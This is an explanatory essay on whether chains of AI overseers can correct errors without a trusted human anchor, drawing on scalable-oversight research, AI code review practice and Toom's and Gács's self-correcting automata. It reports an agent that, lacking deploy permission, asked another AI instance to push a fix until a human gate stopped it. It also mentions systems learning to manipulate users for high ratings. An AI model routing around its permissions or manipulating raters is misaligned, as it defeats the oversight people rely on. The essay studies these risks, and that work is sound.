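# Whether AI systems that oversee each other can correct their own errors without a trusted human anchor

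## Recursive oversight and the trusted anchor

In recursive oversight, AI systems supervise other AI systems, which then supervise further ones. An overseer is any person or system that judges another system's work, such as an engineer who reads a model's code or a second model that does the reading. Recursive oversight belongs to the field of scalable oversight, which *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes as the search for reliable supervision of AI systems that may be more capable than the people or weaker systems judging them. Researchers disagree about whether a recursive scheme can stay reliable by itself or needs something trusted from outside.

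### Why people cannot check everything

Part of the difficulty is volume. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) reports that the number of changes merged each day into the main codebase at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rose from about 2,500 in May 2026 to more than 30,000 in September. At ten minutes a change, reading them all would take more than 600 people working full time.

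Some work is too much for a person to check, even slowly. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) calls a task "beyond human scale" when one person can neither perform it nor take in enough of it to judge how an AI system performed. Its examples include making economic policy and managing the security of a large computer network. People could wait for the results, such as several years of economic growth, but a system learns very slowly from such delayed feedback. They could instead measure something available sooner, such as users' reported satisfaction, but a system trained heavily to raise that number may learn to manipulate users into giving high ratings.

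*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) draws on decades of automation research to argue that overseeing machines also makes people worse at overseeing them. People who must repeatedly approve an agent's requests stop reading them closely, and people who rely on a system for long enough lose the skills needed to notice its mistakes. Even diligent checking can mislead people. In an experiment reported in *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), participants researched a GPT-4 model's long answers on the web and became more confident in those answers even when the answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues call this a dependency trap, in which people most want help from AI where human judgement is weak, but need that judgement to know whether the help is any good.

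### A chain of overseers

Recursive oversight is meant to extend a small amount of human checking to work that humans can't check themselves. Suppose a software company wants to use model C, which writes programs too large for any engineer to follow. An engineer can still judge short functions, and uses a few hundred of them to test whether a modest model, A, spots bugs reliably. Model A then checks a stronger model, B, on longer pieces of code, and checks whether B's bug reports are right. Once B passes, it reviews the programs C writes.

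The engineer never reads C's code, and trusts C because of B's verdicts, B because of A's verdicts, and A because of those few hundred functions. If A consistently misses one type of bug, it can approve B even though B misses the same type, and such bugs can then appear in C's programs without any overseer in the chain flagging them.

Engels and colleagues (2025) studied this arrangement, called nested scalable oversight, in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. Trusted models oversee stronger, untrusted models, which then become the trusted models for the next step. The engineer in the example is the first overseer in the chain, and the scheme assumes, but does not show, that this overseer is reliable.

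### What an anchor supplies

An anchor is a point where trusted information or judgement enters an oversight system from outside. The term comes from *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026). An anchor can be a person monitoring the system, a sensor, a set of test questions with known answers, or a specification that someone wrote before the system started running. It can supply a correct starting state, fresh information during operation, or the authority to decide what counts as correct. Claims about whether AI oversight needs an anchor depend on which of these the author means.

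The importance of a correct starting state shows up in a simple reliability model that Li and colleagues use. A system works in steps, and each step is correct with probability at least *p*, provided that all the steps before it were correct. A run of *L* steps that begins from a correct state is then correct throughout with probability at least *p*^*L*. If the designer wants that guarantee to stay at or above some target *τ*, the longest permissible run is

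*L*\* = ⌊ln *τ* / ln *p*⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. With *p* = 0.95 and a target of one half, *L*\* is 13. The formula offers nothing to a run that begins from an error, because *p* describes only steps that follow correct ones. A system can execute every instruction flawlessly on a wrong premise and end up wrong. In the chain of models, the engineer's test of A is what supplies the correct start.

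Fresh information matters because a system's own record is sometimes not enough to tell whether the system has gone wrong. Li and colleagues give the example of a bibliography entry, whose authors, title, journal and year look the same on the page whether or not the cited paper exists. The only way to find out is to search the literature. They cite an audit which found that, early in 2026, about one biomedical paper in 277 cited a work that does not exist.

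Their general result is similar. Suppose two runs of a system leave identical records, but the system drifted from its goal in only one of them. A monitor that reads only the record must return the same verdict for both, so it is wrong about one of them. Adding more monitors that read the same record does not fix this. The result rules out a monitor that is right in every case, but not one that is right in most cases, which would be enough for many purposes.

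Outside corrections can make a system much more reliable. Li and colleagues consider a 100-step task, with *p* again at 0.95 and a checkpoint at least every 13 steps. If each checkpoint repairs a faulty state 99% of the time and leaves correct states alone, the risk that any of the eight checkpoints leaves an error uncorrected is at most 3.8%. Without checkpoints, the same model guarantees only a 0.6% chance that all 100 steps are correct. These figures are illustrative, and a real system might recover from some of its own errors.

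Authority is different because no measurement can provide it. Li and colleagues describe a case in which Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger they could travel first and apply for a reduced fare later. The airline did not allow this. It argued before a tribunal that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, and the tribunal rejected the argument. Studying the chatbot's behaviour would not have revealed the actual refund policy, because that depended on what the airline had decided. Li and colleagues use the term "principal" for the person or institution with the standing to set or revise a system's goal, and they hold that people must keep this role even where machines do all the routine checking.

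A scheme may need one of these things and not the others. A program that checks formal proofs needs somebody to specify the theorem beforehand, but can then run without outside information because the proof contains everything that bears on the verdict. A program that looks for invented references needs constant access to a catalogue, though hardly anyone disputes what it means for a paper to exist. A memory that only has to preserve a message needs the right message at the start and, if it can repair its own damage, nothing afterwards.

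### Self-correction, self-improvement and agreement

Self-correction means that a system removes errors by its own rules, without outside information. A storage device does this when it restores a damaged copy of its data from intact copies. A coding agent that repairs its program after a failed test does not self-correct in this sense, at least when a person wrote the test, because the test supplies that person's standard of correctness. Writers on language models often use the term more loosely, to mean asking a model to reconsider its answer. In earlier experiments that Li and colleagues cite, such prompting could turn correct answers into wrong ones.

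Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the term "recursive self-improvement" for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor without human help. Self-improvement concerns ability, so such a system could become more capable while keeping an error or passing a worse one to its successor. The essay also raises the possibility that rare faults in today's models could compound as models build their successors. The storage device, by contrast, removes errors for years without becoming more capable.

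It is easier to observe that reviewers agree than to tell whether they are right. Five reviewers who return the same verdict may all be right or may all have made the same mistake, and the verdicts alone look the same either way. Voting removes errors when reviewers go wrong on different cases, but when they make the same mistake, the majority verdict is wrong too.

### Two sources of hope, and three proposals

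Engineers have long known how to get reliable results from unreliable parts. If three copies of a component each fail one time in a hundred, independently of the others, their majority vote is wrong only about three times in ten thousand. The device that counts the votes can also fail, but in the 1950s John von Neumann showed that a circuit made entirely of faulty parts can keep its error rate low, as long as each part fails rarely enough and the faults are independent. Andrei Toom and Peter Gács later designed cellular automata, grids of simple cells that update according to the states of their neighbours, which preserve information for as long as they run even though every cell can fail. These circuits and automata have no trusted component, which makes them an attractive model for AI systems that check one another.

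A second reason for optimism, from the theory of computation, is that checking a claim can be far easier than discovering it. Anyone with a calculator can confirm that two numbers multiply to give a third, but even a supercomputer may be unable to find the two numbers from their product. Interactive proofs, which computer scientists introduced in the 1980s, extend this idea to a conversation between a powerful, untrusted prover and a weak verifier. The verifier asks randomly chosen questions that a prover defending a false claim will very probably fail to answer consistently. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) treats a person questioning a language model in these terms. These protocols still need an anchor, because somebody has to play the verifier honestly, but the anchor can be much weaker than the system it checks.

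In 2018 researchers proposed three schemes for supervising AI systems on tasks that people cannot judge directly. Christiano and colleagues proposed iterated amplification, in which a person breaks a hard question into easier ones, copies of the current model answer those, and the model then trains on the combined answer. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate, in which two models argue for opposing answers before a weaker judge. Jan Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modelling, in which models trained to predict human preferences provide feedback for training further models, including more capable reward models.

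### How far AI already reviews AI work

Software companies have begun using recursive oversight before the theory is settled. In March 2026, Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* announced that teams of AI agents were examining nearly every change to the company's code, but that approving a change was "still a human call". By October, some changes no longer needed human approval. Claude writes about 90% of the code of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and Wang reports that machines now do most of the reading too. A second agent reviews each change before the author submits it. More agents then look for bugs in parallel, and others check their work by voting on whether each reported bug is real. Finally, a classifier sorts changes by risk and determines whether two people, one person or nobody must approve each one, though some parts of the code always require a person.

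Between June and September, the number of merged changes more than doubled, while the share the team later had to undo fell by more than 40%. These figures are encouraging, but they are the company's own account of its product, and a team can undo only the mistakes it has noticed. Anthropic also looked back at the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai service and estimated that automated review would have caught roughly a third of them.

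This practice uses all three kinds of anchor. Clinton, in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, explains that new AI reviewers start on probation, during which people must approve their comments and the security team tries to slip malicious changes past them. This is an attempt to secure a correct starting state. After probation, people inspect a sample of each reviewer's approvals, with more attention to the risky ones, and incidents in the running software provide further outside information. Authority is defined in a policy file, which Anthropic's *Claude Approvals* describes as setting how many people must approve a change to each part of the code and where Claude may approve.

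Clinton also recounts a failure involving an agent that diagnosed incidents but had no permission to deploy repairs. After a model upgrade, it contacted another Claude instance, which could write code, and asked it to push the fix. The request reached a human review gate, which stopped it. Nobody had planned for that link between the two agents, so a map of who was supposed to check whom would not have included it.

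The practice extends well past one company. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. Of these, 47% said their organisations rely on AI agents to review code that those same agents wrote, and only 14% said their organisations had clear and consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated code. A vendor of AI code review sponsored the survey, so the first figure may overstate how common the practice is. Kobie (2026), in *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents*, describes a new product that lets agents review, fix and approve changes, and reports Anthropic's warning that it may miss bugs and security vulnerabilities. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) opposes this trend, arguing that until AI review is proven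 adequate, it cannot substitute for people understanding the systems they build.

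## How Toom's and Gács's automata correct their own errors

A cellular automaton is a grid of cells, each in one of a small number of states. At each time step, all cells update at once, and the same fixed rule determines each cell's next state from its own state and the states of a few neighbours. The grid can be a line, a plane or higher-dimensional, and most of the theorems concern infinite grids.

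In a noisy automaton, each cell usually follows the rule, but at every step it has a small chance of landing in a state the rule did not prescribe. This is called a fault, and it can put the cell in any of the wrong states.

The basic test of such a system is whether it can store one bit. Every cell starts at 0 to store a 0, or at 1 to store a 1. Gács, in *Reliable Cellular Automata with Self-Organization*, counts the bit as remembered if, for some positive fault rate, at every later time each cell has more than a two-thirds chance of holding the original value. Some cells will be wrong at any moment, but the automaton only has to keep them from becoming the majority.

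### Why a backup copy is not enough

Suppose a machine stores two copies of a bit and compares them once an hour, and each copy has a one-in-a-thousand chance of flipping between comparisons. If one copy flips, the machine detects a mismatch but can't tell which copy is right. With a third copy, it can restore the bit to the majority value. But in about three of every million hours, two of the three copies will flip, and the machine will restore the wrong value. This takes 38 years on average. Adding more copies delays the error, but no fixed number prevents it forever.

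Keeping two copies of a memory works less well as the memory grows. If each copy holds many thousands of bits, faults will strike both in nearly every interval. Gács concludes that correction has to be built into every part of the machine and run all the time.

Von Neumann's circuits of 1956 work this way. He replaced each wire with a bundle of wires that all carry the same bit, multiplied the gates to match, and added a small circuit called a restoring organ to each bundle. According to *Probabilistic cellular automata with Andrei Toom* (Gács, 2023), if each gate fails with probability *ε* and a fraction of less than 5*ε* of the wires entering the organ carry the wrong bit, then less than 2*ε* of the wires leaving it do. For gates that fail once in a thousand uses, the organ takes a bundle with less than 0.5% of its wires wrong and brings that below 0.2%, which leaves room for errors from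 the next layer of gates. A circuit of *N* gates grows to a size of order *N* log *N*, and the probability that its final answer is wrong is proportional to *ε*.

In this model only the gates fail. The wiring is dense, varies from place to place (von Neumann connected the wires by random permutations) and must stay exactly as designed. A cellular automaton needs much simpler wiring, since each cell connects to a few nearby cells in the same pattern everywhere. It therefore comes closer to a system with no trusted part.

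### Toom's rule

The best-known self-correcting automaton, now called Toom's rule, runs on a two-dimensional grid of cells, each with two possible states. At each step, every cell takes the majority value among itself, its northern neighbour and its eastern neighbour. Three Soviet researchers simulated the rule in 1969, and in 1974 Andrei Toom provided the method for proving that it works.

In this example, faults have produced a 3 by 3 island of 1s in a grid of 0s, and the rule then runs without further faults. In the diagram, north is up and # marks a wrong cell.

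```
start    step 1   step 2   step 3   step 4   step 5
# # #    # # .    # . .    . . .    . . .    . . .
# # #    # # #    # # .    # . .    . . .    . . .
# # #    # # #    # # #    # # .    # . .    . . .
  9        8        6        3        1        0
```

At the first step only the north-east corner changes, because its northern and eastern neighbours are both 0 and outvote it. Every other cell of the island has a 1 to its north or east, which together with its own 1 makes a majority. Once the corner is 0, the two island cells next to it also have 0s to their north and east, so they flip at the second step. The island never spreads south or west, because a 0 just outside those sides has only one 1 among its three votes.

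The same thing happens to an island of any shape. Any island fits inside a right-angled triangle with its right angle at the south-west. Each step moves the long side of the triangle inward by one cell while the other two sides do not move, so the island vanishes after a number of steps proportional to its width. New faults slow this down, but Gács notes that if they are rare, the island still shrinks at a constant speed.

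That argument is only a sketch, because in a noisy grid new islands keep forming and may merge before the rule clears them. Toom's stability theorem of 1980 addresses this problem for monotone two-state rules, in which switching inputs from 0 to 1 never switches the output from 1 to 0. Such a rule is an eroder if, without faults, it removes every finite island of wrong cells in finite time. By the theorem, every monotone eroder is stable, meaning that at noise level *ε* the probability that a given cell is wrong at a given time stays below some bound *h*(*ε*). This bound is the same for all cells and times, and it goes to zero as *ε* does. Toom's rule treats 0s and 1s alike, so the all-0 and all-1 states are both stable and the grid can store a bit.

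*Peierls bounds from Toom contours* (Swart, Szabó and Toninelli, 2022) sets out a simple geometric test for eroders. The test uses the smallest groups of neighbours that can determine the outcome by agreeing. Joining up the cells in each group gives a shape, and a monotone rule is an eroder exactly when these shapes have no point in common. For Toom's rule, the groups are the three possible pairs: self and north, self and east, and north and east. These pairs give the three sides of a triangle, and no point lies on all three sides, so Toom's rule is an eroder.

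The proof of stability works backwards from a wrong cell to the faults responsible for it. In Gács's outline of the general method, every wrong cell must have behind it a certain kind of structure containing some number *k* of faults. There are at most *c*^*k* such structures with *k* faults, for some constant *c*, and each occurs with probability at most *ε*^*k*. The chance that the cell is wrong is then at most the sum of (*cε*)^*k* over all *k*, which is small when *ε* is well below 1/*c*. The structures in Toom's own proof are complicated, and *A new version of Toom's proof* (Gács, 2021) is one of several attempts to simplify it.

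Toom's rule can protect a computation as well as a single bit. In 1988 Gács and John Reif took an arbitrary one-dimensional automaton and replaced each cell with a plane of cells, all holding copies of that cell's symbol. Toom's rule corrects errors in each plane, and between corrections the original automaton's rule advances the computation. For a computation that uses *S* cells and runs for *T* steps, the number of copies per symbol needs to grow only as fast as the square of log(*ST*).

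### Why a symmetric vote fails

Toom's choice of neighbours matters because a majority vote among five cells, namely a cell and its four nearest neighbours, can leave errors in place permanently. In a 2 by 2 island of errors, each cell and its two neighbours in the island make up three of the five votes, so the island stays for ever even if no further fault occurs. The same is true of any larger rectangle.

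Suppose that faults only turn 0s into 1s. Rectangles of 1s can then grow but not shrink. Two adjacent faults against a flat side both persist, because each has its own vote, the other's, and that of the rectangle's cell behind it. Any single fault at the end of the new row then persists too, so the row spreads along the side. On an infinite grid, rectangles large enough to start this process appear somewhere by chance, and the 1s eventually take over. By Toom's theorem, this happens at any positive fault rate.

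Noise that pushes towards one state more often than the other is called biased. Lake and Ro (2025) explain in *Squeezing codes* why it is harder to resist. If the noise favours the state of an island, it moves the island's edge outward at a constant speed, so the rule has to move the edge inward at a constant speed too. A symmetric vote shrinks a large island only because the island's edge curves, and larger islands have gentler curves. Gács puts the inward speed at about 1/*n* for an island of width *n*, so beyond some size the noise makes the island grow. Under Toom's rule, the inward speed does not depend on the island's size.

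Simulations suggest that the symmetric vote keeps its bit if the noise is perfectly even, but Swart and colleagues describe proving this as a long-standing open problem.

Shapes other than Toom's triangle also work. In *Exploring the Landscape of Non-Equilibrium Memories with Neural Cellular Automata*, Pajouheshgar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025) proved that a majority vote among a set of cells in a 3 by 3 block resists weak noise of any bias exactly when rotating that set by a half-turn changes it. They also trained small neural networks to find other rules, and 37 of 1,000 training runs produced a robust memory. Good rules are therefore numerous but hard to find, even with a search designed for the purpose.

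Cells don't all have to use the same asymmetric vote, but some mixtures probably fail. Each cell could choose at random, at every step, between four versions of Toom's rule that face north-east, north-west, south-west and south-east. Each version is an eroder by itself, but Swart and colleagues conjecture that the equal mixture is unstable, because edges no longer steadily retreat in any direction. But on a triangular grid, Swart, Szabó and Toninelli (2025) proved in *Peierls bounds from random Toom contours* that an equal mixture of three differently oriented votes is stable.

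### Gács's hierarchy

This geometry doesn't help on a line. The left end of an island of 1s and the right end of an island of 0s both have 0s to the left and 1s to the right, so the nearby cells don't indicate which way the boundary should move. Under a local majority vote, the ends of an island drift at random while new islands appear. In 1978 Gács, Georgii Kurdyumov and Leonid Levin found a simple rule that clears islands from a line once the faults stop, but it fails under strongly biased noise. Researchers came to suspect that every noisy one-dimensional automaton loses its bit. Gács refuted this conjecture in 1986, building on a sketch by Kurdyumov, and published a longer construction in 2001.

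Gács's automaton groups its cells into blocks called colonies. Each cell stores its address within the colony and a share of the colony's information. In one of his toy examples, a cell holds 12 bits, of which five give its address among 31 places and one carries information. Over a work period of many steps, the colony computes one step of a single cell in a second, simulated automaton. It also uses the information its cells hold jointly to repair any cell that has gone wrong.

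The simulated cells can fail too, so they form their own colonies, which simulate a third automaton, and so on without end. If each colony has 31 cells, one cell of the third automaton takes up 961 physical cells. Only the lowest level is hardware, and the levels above it are simulated. *A reliable Turing machine* (2021) stresses this about a later machine built on the same plan.

Each level deals with larger damage than the one below. At the lowest level, a vote among three cells can repair an isolated fault, according to *Fixed Point Constructions in Tilings and Cellular Automata* (2021). A burst of faults may damage an entire colony so badly that it can't repair itself. But that colony is a single wrong cell in the second-level automaton, which corrects it with help from neighbouring colonies.

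The construction is hard because faults can corrupt the hierarchy itself. The addresses and the timing of the work periods are stored in the states of cells, which have no protection from faults. A long run of faults can even produce a stretch of cells that resembles a valid colony. Gács's solution is to make fragments of colonies destroy themselves, after which intact neighbours rebuild the missing part.

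Gács's result is enormously complicated. Lake and Ro call even a numerical implementation prohibitively daunting, and *Simulation of Gacs' Automaton* (2024) reports only a partial one. The automaton's existence shows that a stack of unreliable levels can correct its own errors, but it offers little practical guidance on building one.

### The squaring map and its threshold

Extra levels help because each one makes errors rarer. A colony survives any single fault in a work period, so the simulated cell goes wrong only if at least two faults strike close together. If one fault has probability *e*, two particular faults both occur with a probability of about *e*². Gács shows that damage at a rate of *ε* at one level becomes damage at a rate of roughly *ε*² at the next.

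There are many pairs of places where two faults could do harm. A simplified model gathers them into one constant *C*, so that the error rates at successive levels follow

*e*ₖ₊₁ = *C e*ₖ².

Multiplying both sides by *C* gives *C e*ₖ₊₁ = (*C e*ₖ)², so each level squares the quantity *Ce*. After *k* levels

*e*ₖ = (1/*C*) (*C e*₀)^(2^*k*).

Squaring makes a number between 0 and 1 smaller and a number above 1 larger, so the threshold is *e*₀ = 1/*C*. With 100 harmful pairs, the threshold is 1%, and three starting rates develop as follows.

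| Level | Start at 0.5% | Start at 0.9% | Start at 1.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 0.9% | 1.2% |
| 1 | 0.25% | 0.81% | 1.4% |
| 2 | 0.063% | 0.66% | 2.1% |
| 3 | 0.0039% | 0.43% | 4.3% |
| 4 | 0.000015% | 0.19% | 18% |
| 5 | 0.0000000002% | 0.034% | above 100%, so no guarantee |

Below the threshold, the error rate falls rapidly as levels are added, though slowly at first if it starts close to 1%. Above the threshold, each added level raises the error rate. Starting rates of 0.9% and 1.2% give similar results at the first level, so testing only that level would be a poor guide to how the whole stack behaves.

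The constant *C* may grow a little from level to level. If it started at 100 and doubled at each level, the threshold would fall only to 0.5%. If *C* grew by repeated squaring, the threshold would fall to zero, because each level would add errors as fast as it removed them.

### What the theorems assume

The faults must be transient. A fault changes a cell's state but not its rule, so the cell follows the correct rule again at the next step. Gács calls this assumption essential. The fault rate must also never exceed a small constant threshold, though it need not fall as the grid grows or as time passes.

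The third assumption limits how often faults coincide. Write *E* for the random set of all places in space and time at which a fault occurs. The condition is that for every finite set *S* of such places,

Prob(*S* ⊆ *E*) ≤ *ε*^|*S*|,

where |*S*| is the number of places in *S*. Any particular two faults occur together with probability at most *ε*², any three with probability at most *ε*³, and so on.

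Independent faults of probability *ε* satisfy this condition, but faults don't have to be independent to satisfy it. Gács suggests picturing an adversary who arranges the faults to do as much damage as possible, limited only by the inequality. The adversary may bias the faults or make them depend on everything that has happened so far.

The adversary can't make many faults occur together. Suppose one event in a million disables 100 particular cells at once. Then *ε*^100 must be at least one in a million, which forces *ε* up to 0.87, far above any threshold, even though each cell fails very rarely. The obvious worry about AI overseers built from the same model is that they will fail from a common cause like this. The inequality also rules out lasting breakdowns, because *S* can contain the same cell at many times. The probability that a given cell goes wrong at 100 given steps in a row is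 at most *ε*^100.

Toom's theorem also assumes that all cells update at once. This requires a completely reliable shared clock, as Lake and Ro observe, so the clock is in effect a trusted component.

Lawrence Gray proved in 1999 that Toom's rule still works without a common clock, when cells update at independent random times, and Gács's automaton of 2001 needs no common clock either. Lake and Ro devised a family of rules in which wrong cells of one state spread north and south while those of the other spread east and west, so that an island of wrong cells gets longer and thinner until it disappears. In their simulations, most of these rules still work without a clock, but one loses its starting state very quickly, even without noise. Chakraborty and Lee (2026) have since proved, in *Renormalization for Robust Memory without Synchronization*, that the simplest rule of the family is stable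 without a clock, even if the noise is biased and the two kinds of update run at different rates.

Toom's and Gács's automata need no trusted cell, but they still rely on a sound rule and an intact grid. Their starting state also comes from outside, and they preserve it whether or not it is correct.

### How much noise the rules tolerate

In simulations by Pajouheshgar and colleagues, a cell departs from the rule with probability *p* and takes a random value. If the noise is unbiased, half of these values are 0 and half are 1, so a departure often does no harm. Under this noise, Toom's rule keeps its bit up to a *p* of about 14%, and a vote among the northern, north-eastern, eastern, southern and western neighbours keeps it up to about 26%. If every random value is the same, the second rule's threshold drops to about 4%. Part of this drop occurs because only half of the unbiased values are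 wrong, so 26% noise pushes only 13% of updates towards the wrong state. Even so, the rule tolerates only about a third as many harmful faults when no faults push towards the correct state.

Biased faults weaken Toom's rule too. Swart and colleagues estimate from simulations that it withstands a fault rate of about 5.3% when all faults go one way. In *Protecting information via probabilistic cellular automata*, Ray, Laflamme and Kubica (2023) measured thresholds for the sweep rule, a close relative of Toom's rule on a triangular grid. The threshold was 19.7% for unbiased noise and 6.7% when seven in eight faults went the same way.

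| Rule | Unbiased noise | Biased noise | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toom's rule | about 14% | about 5.3%, all faults one way | Pajouheshgar and colleagues; Swart and colleagues |
| Asymmetric five-cell vote, random update times | about 26% | about 4%, all faults one way | Pajouheshgar and colleagues |
| Same vote, simultaneous updates | about 32% | about 5%, all faults one way | Pajouheshgar and colleagues |
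| Sweep rule | 19.7% | 6.7%, seven faults in eight one way | Ray and colleagues |
| Symmetric five-cell vote | stability unproved | 0, all faults one way | Swart and colleagues |

The two figures for Toom's rule come from different simulations, so their ratio is only approximate, but the direction of the effect is clear. *Noise-resilient sequential circuits for generating quantum order* (2026) also finds that Toom's rule fails at lower noise levels as the bias grows, and *Generic two-phase coexistence in nonequilibrium systems* shows that the rule can tolerate more bias when the noise is weaker. Whether one of these systems is safe therefore depends on which way its faults are biased as well as how often they occur.

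The proven bounds on the threshold for Toom's rule are much weaker than the simulation results. The best proven lower bound, from Swart and colleagues, is 1 in 12,000, which is over 600 times lower than the value they found by simulation. The same researchers had earlier proved a bound of about 1 in 10 billion, which Hartarsky and Szabó (2022) raised to 2.8 in a million in *Subcritical bootstrap percolation via Toom contours*. Hartarsky and Szabó also sketch an argument that the threshold is below 24.5%. The theorems establish that a threshold exists, but estimating its actual value requires simulation.

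### How long a finite grid remembers

A real system has finitely many cells, and every finite noisy automaton eventually loses its stored bit. At each step there is a tiny probability that faults hit enough cells at once to flip the bit, and given enough time this will happen.

When the noise rate *p* is below the threshold *p*_c, Toom's and Gács's automata keep their bit for a time that grows exponentially with the size of the grid. Pajouheshgar and colleagues simulated the asymmetric five-cell vote with random update times and unbiased noise. Their results suggest that the probability of a square grid with sides of *L* cells losing its bit within about 5*L* steps scales as (*p*/*p*_c)^(1.3*L*). At half the threshold, lengthening each side by ten cells makes such a failure about 8,000 times less likely.

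Below the noise threshold, a larger grid preserves its memory for longer. Ray and colleagues found that with strongly biased noise just above the threshold, this holds only up to a certain size, beyond which every further enlargement shortens the memory.

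## Why stability is not correctness

A system is stable in a state if sufficiently rare faults leave it close to that state. An automaton that can store a 0 for a very long time can store a 1 just as well, and no one can tell from its rule which of the two someone meant to store. Grounding is whatever ties the state a system preserves to the truth, or to the standard people intended.

A group of AI overseers can keep a verdict stable even if nothing ties it to the truth. Suppose every overseer classifies a certain library function as safe to call with unchecked input, and each one regularly adopts the majority verdict of a few others. An overseer that departs from the shared verdict because of a fault soon returns to it. The verdict can therefore survive thousands of individual faults, whether or not the function is safe.

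The memory theorems apply to false values as well as true ones. Gács's definition of remembering covers every value the stored information can take. Under Toom's rule, swapping 0s and 1s turns a run that preserves a 0 into one that preserves a 1.

### The symmetry argument

The same swap shows why voting alone cannot find the truth. Take a grid in which 1 is the right answer and 0 is the wrong one, and make four assumptions:

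- The rule treats the two symbols alike, so flipping every cell before a step has the same effect as flipping every cell after it.
- The noise treats the two symbols alike.
- Any starting configuration is exactly as likely as its flipped version.
- Nothing enters from outside while the grid runs.

Under these assumptions, every possible run has an equally likely mirror image in which the right and wrong cells are swapped. At any later time, each cell therefore has exactly a one-half chance of being right. The grid may be almost unanimous by then, but it is as likely to settle on 0 as on 1. A grid whose cells have a better than one-half chance of being right must break at least one of the assumptions.

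Toom's rule satisfies the assumption that a rule treats the two symbols alike, but many good memory rules do not. None of the 37 that Pajouheshgar and colleagues found by training does. Each of them still preserves both all-0 and all-1, so an asymmetric rule, like a symmetric one, can preserve a state whether or not it is correct.

A rule can also favour one symbol when the cells disagree. In *A Toom Rule That Increases the Thickness of Sets*, Gács (2001) studies a variant of Toom's rule on a square grid whose opposite edges join up. Toom's rule can leave bands of 1s that run all the way round such a grid. The variant applies Toom's rule twice and then sets a cell to 1 if the cell or its southern or western neighbour holds a 1. Small islands of 1s still disappear, but bands that circle the grid now spread until they fill it. Without faults, every starting configuration ends as all-0 or all-1,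 in a time proportional to the width of the grid.

This guarantees agreement but not correctness. If we change the cells of an all-0 starting grid to 1 one at a time, the final outcome must switch from all-0 to all-1 at some point. Two starting grids that differ in a single cell therefore end in opposite agreement. If both grids represent answers to the same question, one of them ends up unanimously wrong. The rule's bias toward 1s helps only if somebody already knows that 1 is the right answer.

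The argument therefore doesn't depend on exact symmetry. If the rule, the noise, the starting state and any outside input are all unrelated to the right answer, the outcome is too. An AI reviewer that reads a program before judging it differs from a cell because its verdict depends on the program. It learned to judge programs in training, from human writing and from tests with known results, so its rule contains some information about the truth. The argument applies fully only where overseers defer to one another without examining the case.

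### Noise that leans towards the truth

Random faults might happen to favour the right answer. The blog post *A Paradox of Toom's Rule?* compares how such a bias affects Toom's rule and the Ising model, a standard model of a magnet in which neighbouring cells tend to align. With no outside field, the Ising model can stay mostly up or mostly down at low temperatures, but any field, however weak, leaves only one of these states stable. Under Toom's rule, both states remain stable over a range of biases in the faults.

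A grid that runs Toom's rule and starts out wrong will therefore stay wrong even if its faults lean towards the truth, unless those faults are frequent enough. By contrast, one-way faults overwhelm the symmetric five-cell vote at any positive rate. If those faults push towards the right answer, the grid can recover from a completely wrong start, but recovery takes longer when faults are rarer.

### An automaton that organises itself

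In the 2001 version of Gács's one-dimensional automaton, every cell begins in the same state, which encodes a short message *s*. The hierarchy then grows by itself, so its levels and the cells' addresses don't have to be in place at the start.

It grows from what Gács calls germs. A germ begins as a single cell and grows to the right, roughly doubling in size at each stage, until it is large enough to fill three colonies. A germ at a later stage displaces one at an earlier stage. When two germs at the same stage meet, coin tosses determine which grows over the other. Germs that reach full size produce colonies, and the cells these colonies simulate repeat the process one level up.

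The organisation takes time to form. For an infinite line, Gács bounds the chance that it is still inadequate at time *t* by a quantity proportional to *t*^(−0.4). Ignoring the constant factor, the bound falls to 1% only after about 100,000 units of time.

The message is set entirely at the start. Each cell stores it in a field called its colour, and new cells inherit their colour from existing ones. The coin tosses affect which germ grows but never its colour. Gács writes out the proof for a line of blue cells and notes that it holds for every other colour. If every cell starts with the wrong colour, the automaton builds the same hierarchy and uses it to protect the wrong message.

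The rule also has to be right from the beginning. Gács builds the simulation program into the rule of every cell, because faults could alter a program stored in the cells' states. The theorem applies when all cells start with the same message, so it provides no way to identify the true message when they start with different ones. By analogy, a group of AI overseers might divide up the work without anyone assigning roles, but its standard of correctness would still come from whatever its members held at the start.

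### A worked example of outside checks

The remaining way to break the tie is to bring in information while the system runs. In a hypothetical system, a very large group of overseers holds verdicts on whether the library function is safe. At each step, every overseer adopts the majority verdict of three others chosen at random. An outside check then gives the correct verdict to a randomly chosen share *h* of the overseers.

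If a share *x* of the group is wrong, exactly two of the three peers are wrong with probability 3*x*²(1−*x*), and all three are wrong with probability *x*³. These add up to 3*x*² − 2*x*³. After the checks, the wrong share becomes

*x*′ = (1 − *h*)(3*x*² − 2*x*³).

Suppose every overseer starts out wrong and *h* is 5%. The share that is wrong falls to 95%, then to 94.3% and 94.1%, and settles at 94.0%. At that point the voting switches corrected overseers back to the wrong verdict as fast as the checks correct them. Without the voting, the same checks would bring the wrong share below 10% in 45 steps.

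To find how much checking is enough, look for a positive wrong share that stays the same from one step to the next. Setting *x*′ = *x* and dividing by *x* gives

1 = (1 − *h*)(3*x* − 2*x*²).

The maximum of 3*x* − 2*x*² is 9/8, at *x* = 3/4. The equation therefore has a solution only if 1 − *h* is at least 8/9, so *h* can be at most 1/9, or about 11.1%. Above that rate, the wrong state disappears and the group moves to the truth from any starting point. With *h* at 15%, a group that starts entirely wrong drops below half wrong at the tenth step and below 1% wrong at the fifteenth.

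For lower rates, the equation has two solutions. A group that starts out all wrong settles at the larger one, and voting starts to help only once the wrong share falls below the smaller one.

| Share checked at each step | An all-wrong group settles at | Barrier to recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% wrong | 50% wrong |
| 1% | 99.0% wrong | 51.0% wrong |
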